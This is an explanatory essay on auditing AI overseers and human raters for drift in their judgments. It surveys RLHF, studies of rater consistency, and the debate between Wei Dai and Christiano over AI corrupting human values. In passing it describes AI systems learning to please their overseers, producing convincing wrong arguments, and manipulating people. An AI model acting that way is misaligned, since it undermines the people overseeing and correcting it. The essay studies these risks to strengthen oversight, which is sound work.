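# Auditing AI overseers against their earlier judgments

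## What does it mean to audit overseers against their earlier judgments, and why do it?

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge which outputs are good. These people compare, score and correct a chatbot's answers, and approve or block the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision. An overseer is anyone who does this work, or an AI model that does it in a person's place. A verdict is an overseer's recorded judgment on one case. Overseers can change their standards over time, and the systems they oversee may be part of the reason. A snapshot audit checks for such changes. The auditor stores a set of cases with the verdicts that overseers gave on them at one date (a snapshot), gives the same cases to overseers months or years later without announcing it, and compares the two sets of verdicts.

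The comparison can show that an overseer's verdicts have changed. But people change their minds for good reasons too, and the main question about the method is whether it can distinguish such changes from a decline in judgment.

### How verdicts steer an AI system

The usual verdict in training is a preference label. A rater reads a question and two answers and marks the better answer. Since people are slow and expensive, developers train a second model on these labels to predict what raters would choose. This reward model gives every answer a score r, and in its standard form the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

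P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even chance that a person will prefer either one, and if one answer leads by a point, its chance is about 73%. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Then they train the chatbot to produce answers that score high. The reward model can score millions of answers that no person will read. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers skip the separate reward model and fit the chatbot directly to the recorded choices.

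Small habits in the raters can therefore have large effects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, discusses the known tendency of reward models to favor long answers. Raters may like informative answers, which happen to be longer. But a rater who is tired or cannot follow the content may also judge quality by length. The reward model then learns this shortcut, and training exaggerates it.

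Approving an agent's work is a more direct kind of steering. A coding agent proposes to delete some files or merge a change, and a person says yes or no. A mistaken yes takes effect at once, with no training run in between. (Developers can train on the record of approvals as well, so the mistake may count twice.)

As AI systems take on harder work, people increasingly cannot judge the output alone. Amplified oversight, as Google DeepMind's researchers call it, uses AI to help them. One model might criticize another's answer, two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge, or a model might gather evidence for a fact-checker. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of the last idea with paid online raters, who had to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. On the 280 sentences where the assisting AI was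 least confident, raters who saw only its search results and quoted evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI had the right answer (79.3% correct against 71.3%) and no worse when it had the wrong one. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. So this kind of help can also make overseers more likely to accept the AI's errors.

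### Wei Dai's worry, and the replies

Most of these designs treat the human as the fixed standard developers use to correct everything else. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, questioned that in two December 2018 posts, which are listed first on the *Human-AI Safety* topic page of the forum LessWrong. Machine learning models that do well on inputs like their training data can fail on unfamiliar ones, and can fail badly on inputs designed to fool them. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People formed their moral reactions in a narrow range of situations, and even an AI system doing its best to help could take them outside that range. It could give them power faster than their moral understanding grows, offer them pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, or produce, at their request, moral arguments that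 are wrong but extremely convincing.

Dai's second concern was deliberate manipulation, where he thought the attacker has the easier job. An attacker can check whether the target has been persuaded, but a defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a good general test for that. *What failure looks like* credits Dai with a version of this contrast, in which persuading a person is easy to measure but helping them work out what is true is hard. Trial and error therefore works for persuading people but not for helping them find the truth.

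Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the problem was real but thought the analogy was weaker than it looks. He accepted that quick intuitive reactions would go wrong in very unfamiliar situations. But he argued that people can also reason explicitly and notice when they don't understand a situation, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments quite unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, and that a safeguard that usually works against human persuaders might fail against much stronger ones. Shah hoped that training could remove these weaknesses from the supervisors. Importantly for auditing, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter 38* (2018) adds that drift can be good or bad, and that he expects and wants his own stated preferences to change as he learns more.

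Other participants doubted that the worry made sense. One asked how people can be wrong by their own standards if their values are those standards. Dai replied that some values are plainly more arbitrary than others, and that philosophical reasoning can help sort them. Another participant argued that if people can never recognize the situations in which their values go wrong, the problem has no solution, and if they can recognize them, they are immune. This argument overlooks that a person's ability to recognize an error can change over time. Someone who can't see an error now may have left a record of earlier judgments that an outsider can compare with the current ones, though the earlier judgments could be the mistaken ones.

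Paul Christiano, who developed one of the main approaches to training AI with human feedback, accepted that people have such failures but disagreed with Dai about their size. Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* proposes that people leave economic and military rivalry to AI systems working on their behalf, so that the pressure to win doesn't distort their own thinking about what they want. Christiano concedes that persuasion is a difficulty for the proposal, because people need to talk to one another to think well, and the same conversations can be used to manipulate them. In the exchange under the post, Dai guessed that bad deliberation would lose more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from failures that the wisest living people could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. Dai cited the decline he saw in public argument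 and suggested that norms of reasoning may drift at random, as clothing fashions do. Christiano saw little evidence of widespread permanent backsliding, though he rated the problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment.

Neither of them had measurements to support the figures, which are best read as reflections of temperament. In November 2025, Dai still included human-AI safety in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, his list of underexplained problems. A snapshot audit cannot settle an argument about the long-run future of human values, but it can measure one small part of the worry, which is whether the people who steer a particular AI system still judge the same cases the same way they or their predecessors did.

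### What the audit compares

An ordinary quality report cannot show whether overseers' standards have changed. Suppose overseers approved 70% of a system's outputs in January and 80% in December. The system may have improved, or the overseers may have become more lenient. Both may be true if the system has learned what pleases them. On repeated cases (cases from the snapshot that overseers see again), the outputs are identical on both dates, so an improvement in the system cannot explain a change in approval.

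The most direct method is to give the repeated cases to the person who first judged them. This removes differences between people, but the person may remember the cases or may have left the job. An auditor can instead use different people in the same role, which is often the only practical choice and tests the organization's standard more than any individual's. But two competent people disagree about some cases even on the same day, so the auditor needs to know how much they disagree before attributing a difference to the passage of time.

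Auditors can also keep an AI model that acted as overseer in January and run it, unchanged, alongside its December successor. Similarly, a reward model trained on January's human labels can serve as a rough stand-in for January's raters. Unlike an archive of old verdicts, a stored model can judge cases that did not exist in January. But the reward model's output is a prediction of what people would have said, and it should be trusted least on cases unlike those in its training data.

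In the simplest version of this audit, a nurse might judge 200 of a chatbot's answers to questions about medicines in January, and the same 200 again in December.

| | Approved in December | Rejected in December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in January | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Rejected in January | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Approval rises from 140 cases to 160, or from 70% to 80%. The flip rate is the share of repeated cases whose verdict changed in either direction, which is 40 out of 200, or 20%. The net shift is the share that flipped toward approval minus the share that flipped toward rejection, which is 15% minus 5%, or 10 points. An auditor needs both figures because twenty flips, all toward approval, would give the same net shift with half the flip rate, and would suggest a much steadier judge whose standard had moved.

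Row by row, the nurse reversed only 7% of the January approvals but half of the January rejections. If the rejections were meant to stop dangerous advice, the 50% reversal rate is alarming, and it is not apparent from the modest 10-point shift.

Researchers who study agreement between raters usually report a further number, Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It corrects for the agreement that would arise by luck. The nurse gave the same verdict twice on 160 cases, so the observed agreement is 0.80. Now imagine two judges who ignore the answers altogether, one approving 70% of cases at random and the other 80%. Both would approve 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the cases and both would reject 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which makes a chance agreement of 0.62. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the real judge filled:

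κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly every case gets the same verdict, as often happens with approvals of agent actions. If an overseer approves 190 of 200 actions both times, but the ten it rejects are entirely different the second time, raw agreement is 90% while kappa is slightly below zero.

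However, kappa is close to useless for detecting drift. If the 10 and the 30 in the nurse's table were swapped, so that she became stricter over the year, kappa would be exactly the same. If there were 20 flips each way, so that her approval rate did not change, kappa would still round to 0.47. Kappa measures how consistent the verdicts are, and a systematic shift in one direction barely affects it, so an auditor who reports only kappa can miss the drift the audit is meant to detect.

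### What could lie behind such a table

The nurse may just be inconsistent, since many answers are borderline and she might judge them differently from one day to the next. Such inconsistency tends to produce about as many flips in one direction as the other, provided the auditor did not choose the cases by their first verdict. (If every case had been a January rejection, every flip would have been toward approval.) A 30-to-10 split among 40 flips would rarely happen by chance, but a 3-to-1 split among four flips often would.

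The facts may have changed. If regulators approved a higher dose in June, an answer that was wrong in January is right in December. The rules may also have changed, for example if the company used to require every answer to recommend seeing a doctor and then dropped the requirement. In both cases, the nurse may be judging with the same care and skill as before.

Learning is a change in judgment that comes from better information, reasons or skill. She may have taken a pharmacology course and realized that some answers she had thought reckless were sound. Corruption is a change that comes from anything else. After months of fluent, confident answers, she may have stopped checking the doses, or she may have found that rejections cause trouble under a manager's targets. Any of these changes would move cases from reject to approve. Several can happen at once, and we can't tell from the four counts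 alone how much each contributed.

An answer key, where one exists, helps auditors tell whether later judgments are more accurate than earlier ones. Jain and colleagues had unaided people from the same pool rate the same 1,918 sentences in an early wave and again in a later one, and accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. They attribute the rise to practice, which is plausible, although weaker raters may also have dropped out. The key itself consisted of verdicts from other, more careful human raters. Yet the pool's added skill did not protect raters from the AI's mistakes. In the same later wave, raters from this pool who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than unaided raters on the sentences where the AI was least sure.

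## Why do raters' standards drift, and what do labeling operations do about it?

Raters can get better with practice, as the unaided fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment apparently did. They can also tire, lose interest or gradually come to interpret the instructions differently, so companies that sell labels for AI training check their raters constantly. The usual checks are good at catching careless raters, but a careful rater whose standard has shifted can pass all of them.

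### What the usual checks catch

A gold question is a case with a known answer, mixed into the ordinary work. The operator has experts agree on the answers to a few hundred cases, then inserts one into, say, every twenty tasks, where it looks like any other task. Software scores each rater against the experts' answers. Raters who fall below a cut-off get a warning, more training or no more work, and the operator may throw out their recent labels. Some operators show raters the right answer after a mistake, so that the gold questions also serve as training.

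The score measures agreement with the key, and a key can go out of date. For example, if regulators approve a higher dose than the key allows, a rater who knows about the change fails the question. If the software then displays the key's answer, it teaches raters the outdated limit. Keys also tend to be filled with clear cases, because experts agree on those most easily, so a rater could change half of their verdicts on borderline cases without missing a gold question.

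An attention check is an easier version, such as an obvious picture or an instruction to choose the second option. Anyone who reads it gets it right, so it mostly catches people who click at random. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked at how well such checks had worked in CIFAR-10H, a collection of human labels for 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Each of 2,571 online workers had labeled 200 photographs, with 10 attention checks mixed in. Eighteen workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate on their last 100 photographs than on their first 100, and nine of them had passed the attention checks. One of the nine answered 9 of the 10 checks correctly, even though this worker's accuracy on the photographs fell to about 15% for a stretch in the middle of the session before recovering.

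Only 18 of the 2,571 workers (0.7%) had a large decline on this short, easy task. If every worker had the average accuracy of 94.9%, chance alone would produce a drop this large in perhaps one or two of them, and less accurate workers would have such drops more often. So I don't think CIFAR-10H shows that drift is common.

Ten attention checks can miss a decline in a rater's accuracy during a session. If a rater is right 95% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second, with five checks in each half that are exactly as hard as the real work, the rater has about an 89% chance of getting at least eight of the ten right and so passing CIFAR-10H's 75% cut-off. Real attention checks are usually easier than the work, so the chance of passing would be higher.

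Many tasks have no answer key. Nobody can prove, for example, that one chatbot answer is more helpful than another. For these tasks, operators give some items to two or three raters, who can't see one another's labels, and calculate how often the labels match. They usually correct this measure, called inter-annotator agreement, for chance with kappa or a similar statistic. A dashboard displays it by team, rater and week. If a rater often disagrees with colleagues, the operator can retrain that person or use the majority's label.

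But agreement between raters cannot reveal a drift that they all share. If three raters stop caring whether a chatbot's medical answer mentions side effects, they will go on agreeing, perhaps more than before, since they have one less thing to judge. A fourth rater who still applies the old standard would disagree with them and seem to be the one who had drifted.

### Drift in two long projects

The average on a dashboard can hide raters drifting apart. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, which is spoken in South Africa and Botswana. The students labeled each tweet positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 tweets, then worked through seven batches of 500. The researchers measured agreement with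 a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance, so chance agreement with five labels is 20%.

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two students gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at the start and about 68% at the end. Yet the cumulative kappa for the project was 0.76, which is conventionally considered excellent. A manager who looked only at that figure would have missed the drop from 0.82 to 0.64 in the fifth batch.

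The tweets do not seem to have become harder to label. Agreement was almost the same for long and short tweets, and for tweets that software found easy or hard to identify as Setswana, though neither measure would detect irony. Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement either, because the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was steady. Two of the three students gave longer runs of the same label in the later batches, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labeling on autopilot.

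The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students had labeled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

The researchers suggest that coursework at the end of term led the students to spread the later batches over more days. I am less sure what the table means. The early batches had both short gaps and high agreement, so the gap may just be a marker of something else that changed. The students may also have discussed their labels, since three students who label the same tweet within the same minute may be sitting in the same room. Most of their disagreements were about whether a tweet was negative or neutral, a distinction the researchers call genuinely ambiguous, so near-perfect agreement on it is suspicious.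 If the students did talk, the early kappa was too high and the later fall overstates the drift. In any case, the students' labels diverged, but each batch contained only new tweets, so we can't tell whose standard changed.

Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied the raters who scored lessons by 458 middle school teachers. They used a statistical model to separate changes in the teaching from changes in the raters. They found that the teaching hardly changed, while the raters' severity changed a great deal during their first days of scoring and continued to change for nearly two years. The raters did not settle on a common standard, and the estimated differences between them grew. Still, these trends accounted for only a modest part of the variation in scores, compared with the raters' overall differences and their errors on particular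 lessons.

The distinction between short-term and long-term drift is old in school testing. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) separated a rater's gradual departure from the agreed criteria within one scoring session from differences in how raters apply the criteria in different sessions. The CIFAR-10H workers drifted within a session. A snapshot audit, with months between its two dates, is mainly meant to detect differences between sessions, but fatigue on either date can distort its results.

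Drift does not always do much damage. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes a testing program in which mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable, scoring of short English answers became slightly more severe, and essay scoring moved in both directions depending on the trait. The cumulative effect on a student was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. Measurement Inc. is a test-scoring company with an interest in this result, but I find it believable because a student's score adds up many ratings, and small shifts in different directions can cancel. Drift is a bigger risk in AI training, which can exaggerate a small consistent bias.

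### Fatigue, familiarity and the rater's state

Fatigue is the most obvious cause, though it is hard to guess which way it will shift raters' standards. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study with 197 radiologists, whose rate of correctly clearing healthy scans fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If tiredness was the reason, it made them raise more false alarms rather than clear more scans. An auditor who collects a snapshot at eight in the morning and repeats it just before lunch might therefore be measuring the effect of the time of day.

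Growing familiarity can look like fatigue. Raters who have seen thousands of outputs know what a typical one looks like, consult the guidelines less and work faster, partly because they have become more skilled. The classroom observers' rapid early change may have come from getting used to the scale. If so, a snapshot from a rater's first week would be a poor baseline, because the rater's standard would not yet have settled.

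The rater's emotional state is a more speculative cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material shifts raters' preferences, for example toward answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. They have no measurements of this among people who compare chatbot answers. Their evidence comes mainly from content moderators, who do related work, often for the same contractors.

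The arithmetic in their proposal is useful whatever the cause of a shared shift. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in the altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the average preference moves by f × δ. For example, if a fifth of the labels come from such raters and the shift is 15 points, a 50% preference becomes 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions doesn't remove this 3-point shift, and it adds little precision if the raters resemble one another. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 raters give about as much information as 48 independent ones.

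A move from 50% to 53% increases the score difference in a reward model by about 0.12. In an idealized version of training, the odds of the favored answer over its rival are then multiplied by

e^(0.12/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. Real training will not follow this formula exactly, and all the inputs are illustrative.

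Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would test the idea by checking whether preferences change with hours on the task, or with the recent share of distressing prompts, after controlling for the topic, the model version and any change in the rules. If preferences stay stable, their hypothesis loses support. Developers would have to run the most direct test themselves, because outsiders rarely have records of what each rater saw and when.

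### What happens when bad outputs become rare

A rater's standard can also move because the mix of cases has changed, and the experimental evidence for this cause is much better. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue side of the range throughout. For the other, that share was 50% for the first 200 dots and then fell in steps to 6%. The second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The first group's judgments did not shift.

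This first experiment had only 21 participants, but the effect appeared again in six more experiments. When threatening faces became rare, people judged milder faces to be threatening. In another version, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Neither warning people that blue dots would become less common nor asking them to be consistent prevented the shift. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants seems to have reduced it but did not remove it.

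The experiment works much like a snapshot audit done in one sitting, with the same colors as repeated cases and a control group whose conditions did not change. Early and late verdicts differed in the middle of the color range, but people kept calling the bluest dots blue and the most purple ones not blue, so gold questions made up of clear cases would have missed the whole effect.

Earlier studies had found the opposite. People who search simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives miss more of them when weapons are rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the contradiction to feedback. They had 60 online participants do the dot task twice, once with a message after every dot saying whether the answer was right and once without, and kept the data from 51. In both rounds the share of blue dots dropped from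 50% to 10%. As it dropped, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they got no feedback, as in the earlier dot experiments, and called fewer dots blue when they got it.

Their ability to tell the two kinds of dot apart hardly changed, but their threshold, the amount of evidence they required before saying "blue", did. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are saying no and compensate by saying yes more often, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and compensate by saying yes less often. This habit can persist after the feedback stops. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, participants who had started with feedback did not widen the category when they later worked without it.

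Raters are in a similar position when a company improves its chatbot, because harmful answers become rare. Suppose that in January, 1,000 outputs include 100 plainly harmful ones and 100 borderline ones, and raters flag all the plainly harmful ones and 20 of the borderline ones. By December, only 20 in 1,000 are plainly harmful, and raters flag all of those, but they now also flag 60 of the 100 borderline ones. Flags have fallen by a third, from 120 to 80, while plainly harmful outputs have fallen by 80%. The company underestimates its progress, and if it trains on the flags, it teaches the chatbot to avoid borderline answers that raters would have accepted in January.

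Most raters never learn whether a given label was right, so I expect this widening to be the more common problem. But gold questions with displayed answers give raters feedback, which could push them the other way, toward missing the few bad outputs that remain. These experiments don't show what feedback on one task in twenty would do, because Lyu's participants got it on every dot or not at all. Trained raters with written rules may also keep a steadier standard than students judging colors. Labeling operations could try mixing old harmful outputs in with the new ones to keep the proportion of harmful outputs constant, as it was for the students whose standards did not drift.

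Whether such widening is a mistake depends on the concept. Levari and colleagues note that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones run out, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A rater asked for the best available answer is like the shopper, while one enforcing a rule against instructions for making poisons is more like the officer.

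### Restoring the old standard or following the new one

Operators traditionally respond to drift by retraining raters to their earlier standard. They have raters relabel training examples, explain the answers they got wrong, may hold a calibration meeting to discuss cases, and require raters to pass a test before returning to work. This makes sense when the rule has not changed. But if the raters' standards shifted because they had learned something, retraining removes the improvement along with the errors.

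The alternative is to treat the latest judgments as the ones that count. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, observe that standard training methods give a preference from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday, and treat any conflict between them as noise. Their method fits a chatbot directly to recorded choices, but it multiplies the training penalty for misfitting each choice by a weight

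γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is the time of the choice and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest choices, at t = T − 1, get a weight of 1. With γ at 0.8, choices made six steps earlier get a weight of about 0.26. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into the ordinary one.

Son and colleagues found that this method clearly outperformed methods that ignore time when preferences had drifted, and did about as well when they had not. But they simulated the drift, for instance by labeling older data with one reward model and newer data with another, and they defined success as matching the newest preferences. Their experiments therefore show that the method can follow a change, but not whether a developer should want it to. The method would give labels from the last batch of Setswana tweets, where agreement was worst, almost four times the weight of labels from the first, if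 each batch were one step and γ were 0.8.

Mou and colleagues built their system on the opposite assumption, that the correct answers are fixed while the person's reliability goes up and down. The system decides whether a person or an AI classifier should handle each case, and it sends more cases to the classifier when the person's recent answers have turned out wrong. So if a rater begins to label a familiar kind of case differently, Son's method adopts the new label as an update, while Mou's treats it as an error if it conflicts with the answer key. Recent labels are the better guide to how formal users want a chatbot to sound, but a fixed answer key works better for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. A rater who compares two answers about medicines is judging both tone and accuracy, and usually records both judgments in a single click.

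## How often do people change a label when they see the same item again?

The best estimate is that people change their labels on difficult items about a quarter of the time, even when nothing in particular has happened in between. It helps an operator to know this rate before treating a changed label as an update or an error. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), 16 online workers labeled 200 English texts, then labeled the same texts again two weeks later. They agreed with their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time.

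There were four tasks with 50 items each. Workers judged whether a message was offensive; whether a text was positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither; and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything.

| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Positive, negative or objective | 69.2% | 63.6% |
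| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 80.5% | 76.2% |

Every worker had a perfect approval record on the recruiting platform, and individual self-agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless people do not explain these figures. The 25% flip rate is probably too high for ordinary work, because the researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed. If a tenth of a rater's cases were as hard as these, and the rater changed 5% of the labels on the rest, the overall flip rate would be about 7%. On the other hand, 14 of the 30 people who began the first task did not complete both rounds, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious, which would make the measured rate too low.

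A flip rate of 25% also sounds worse than it is. Suppose a person has a usual answer to each item and departs from it with probability e on any one occasion. With only two labels to choose from, the two answers differ when the person departs exactly once, so

flip rate = 2e(1 − e)

With e at 0.15, the flip rate is 25.5%, almost exactly the figure for offensive language. So someone who gives their usual answer 85% of the time will change about a quarter of their labels on a second viewing, even if their judgment hasn't drifted. An audit needs enough repeated cases to distinguish drift from this inconsistency. Two people with identical usual answers would also disagree with each other 25.5% of the time, so most of the 32% disagreement between workers on offensive language could come from inconsistency within each person.

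Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to explain why labels vary by combining the two kinds of agreement. In their scheme, people who disagree with one another but not with themselves hold different views, while an item on which people also contradict themselves is ambiguous or difficult. More rarely, members of a group agree with one another but not with their earlier selves, which might happen after a public event changes many people's values. A drift shared by a whole team would produce the same pattern. In the first test of the scheme, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but the categories had no significant relationship to the agreement figures. The two researchers also hardly agreed on the sorting, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task.

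### The gap between the two labels

Researchers rarely measure intra-annotator agreement, which is how far one person gives the same items the same labels on two occasions. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported it, more than half of them about machine translation. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten people who had worked on labeling projects, and very few had measured it. One said of checking your own work, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

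Of the 56 papers, 15 did not make the gap between labels clear, and most of the others collected the repeats in the same session. A person who remembers answering "offensive" twenty minutes ago may answer "offensive" again, so the check partly measures memory. The same review describes two experiments in which raters became less consistent as the gap grew, one with gaps from a few minutes to a few days and the other with gaps from a week to a month. Fading memory would produce this decline, but so would real changes in judgment, and both are more likely over a longer gap.

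Changing an item's language seems to affect self-agreement less than one might expect. People tend to find offensive phrases milder in a second language, so Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested whether hate-speech labels would be less stable when the language changed between English and German. They did not find the expected drop, and average self-agreement was 74.5%. The interval was about the same as in the four-task experiment, and the workers came from the same platform. The two results match closely, which is reassuring, but they are weak evidence about full-time raters with long training.

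One way to separate momentary inconsistency from change over time is to repeat items both within and between sessions. In the experiment behind *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), participants chose between two hypothetical transplant patients, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session. Suppose people reversed 10% of these choices within a session and 18% between sessions. The 10% probably understates momentary inconsistency, because people may remember their earlier answers, so the passage of time would account for roughly 8 percentage points at most.

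Showing a pair again in the same order can also create false consistency, because a rater who habitually prefers the first answer will choose it both times. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed raters some pairs of responses again after a substantial delay, in reversed order. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, depending on which quality they were rating. Averages of that size would result if between a fifth and a third of the ratings moved by one point and the rest stayed the same.

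### Steadier judges and harder cases

Experts with a narrow task and recent training change their verdicts much less. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* reports 4,441 pairs of readings in which a pathologist scored the same sample on the first and second day of a course. The pathologists estimated the share of cells carrying PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. Their verdict on whether the share reached 1% changed in 4.1% of the pairs, and their verdict on whether it reached 50% changed in 8.6%. At the 50% cut-off, 171 verdicts changed from negative to positive and 207 from positive to negative, so the share of positive verdicts fell by only 0.8 points. Some pathologists may have remembered samples, though, because the readings were only a day apart.

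The difficulty of the case matters at least as much as expertise. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice, months apart. They repeated their diagnosis in 92% of cases of invasive cancer, 84% of cases of early cancer confined to the milk ducts, and only 53% of cases with abnormal cells that were not cancer. The same doctors would therefore look dependable or erratic depending on which biopsies an auditor chose. An overall flip rate is hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how many cases were borderline.

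### Changes that may be improvements

Annotators can change many of their earlier labels even as their work improves. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied 25 people who labeled AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. They marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, each dialogue contained. The annotators spent a week on 30 dialogues and two weeks on about 175 others, then labeled the first 30 again from scratch.

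Since a dialogue can contain several techniques, the researchers used a version of Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but gives partial credit for overlap. If someone first marks flattery and liking, and later marks flattery and labeling, the two sets of labels share one technique out of three. Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.442, which is low, though agreement between annotators was lower, at about 0.32. Annotators kept about 65% of the original technique labels in the second round, including 74.5% of those for flattery, which is fairly easy to spot, and 40.8% of those for the vaguer "liking". Yet the total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816.

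A person can become more competent without changing any labels, because Markiewicz and colleagues count reaching the same quality in less time as a gain in competence. Their argument that perfect self-agreement would rule out any growth in competence therefore holds only for someone who started with mistakes on those 30 dialogues and could improve only by correcting them. People who change more labels also don't necessarily learn more. The psychologists and communication experts were more consistent with themselves than the teachers, parents and teenagers (0.514 against 0.394), and they also showed more signs of improvement, such as noticing more possible consequences of giving in to the pressure.

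To test whether the later labels were better, the researchers gave AI models either the early or the late labels as examples and measured how well the models predicted labels from the middle of the project. The late labels led to slightly better predictions. With 30 examples, the average overlap with the correct set of techniques was 0.536 using late labels, compared with 0.521 using early ones. But the "correct" sets were the majority labels of the same annotators. The organizers had also held a question-and-answer session after the first round, so the middle and late labels both came from people who had heard the same clarifications. The late labels may have been better examples only because they followed the same conventions as the test labels. The models' scores could have risen even if everyone had adopted the same mistaken reading of a technique after the first week.

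### Stable boundaries, unstable names

People can be consistent about one part of a judgment and inconsistent about another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as contact, exchange or disruption. Shvets did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart, and calculated kappa separately for the boundaries and the functions.

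| Myth | Kappa for boundaries | Kappa for functions |
|---|---|---|
| *Inanna and Enki* | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| *Inanna's Descent* | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| *Gudea Cylinders* | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Shvets had invented the seven functions, so unfamiliarity with them cannot explain the low scores. Many of the changes were small. In *Inanna's Descent*, the starting point of a function moved by one stretch of text 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance.

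Three families of AI models that did the same task showed no consistent gap between the stability of their boundaries and that of their function labels. Shvets therefore suggests that an AI model may have produced a supposedly human annotation if its labels are as stable as its boundaries. This is a lot to conclude from one human reader, especially since one of the models, Gemini, had nearly as large a gap as Shvets on the *Gudea Cylinders*. The models also repeated the task almost immediately, while Shvets repeated it months later. Without a second human reading after a short interval, it is unclear how much of the change came from reinterpretation over those months and how much from uncertainty in the moment.

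The distinction is still useful for audits. Someone reviewing a coding agent's work might notice the same risky step in January and in December, but call it serious the first time and minor the second. An auditor who stored only the final approval couldn't tell this change in judgment from a failure to notice the step.

### Errors, ambiguous items and new definitions

The largest collections of second labels come from projects to correct AI datasets. The classic example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers have compared image-recognition systems on its 50,000 validation images for more than a decade, mostly using labels from 2012.

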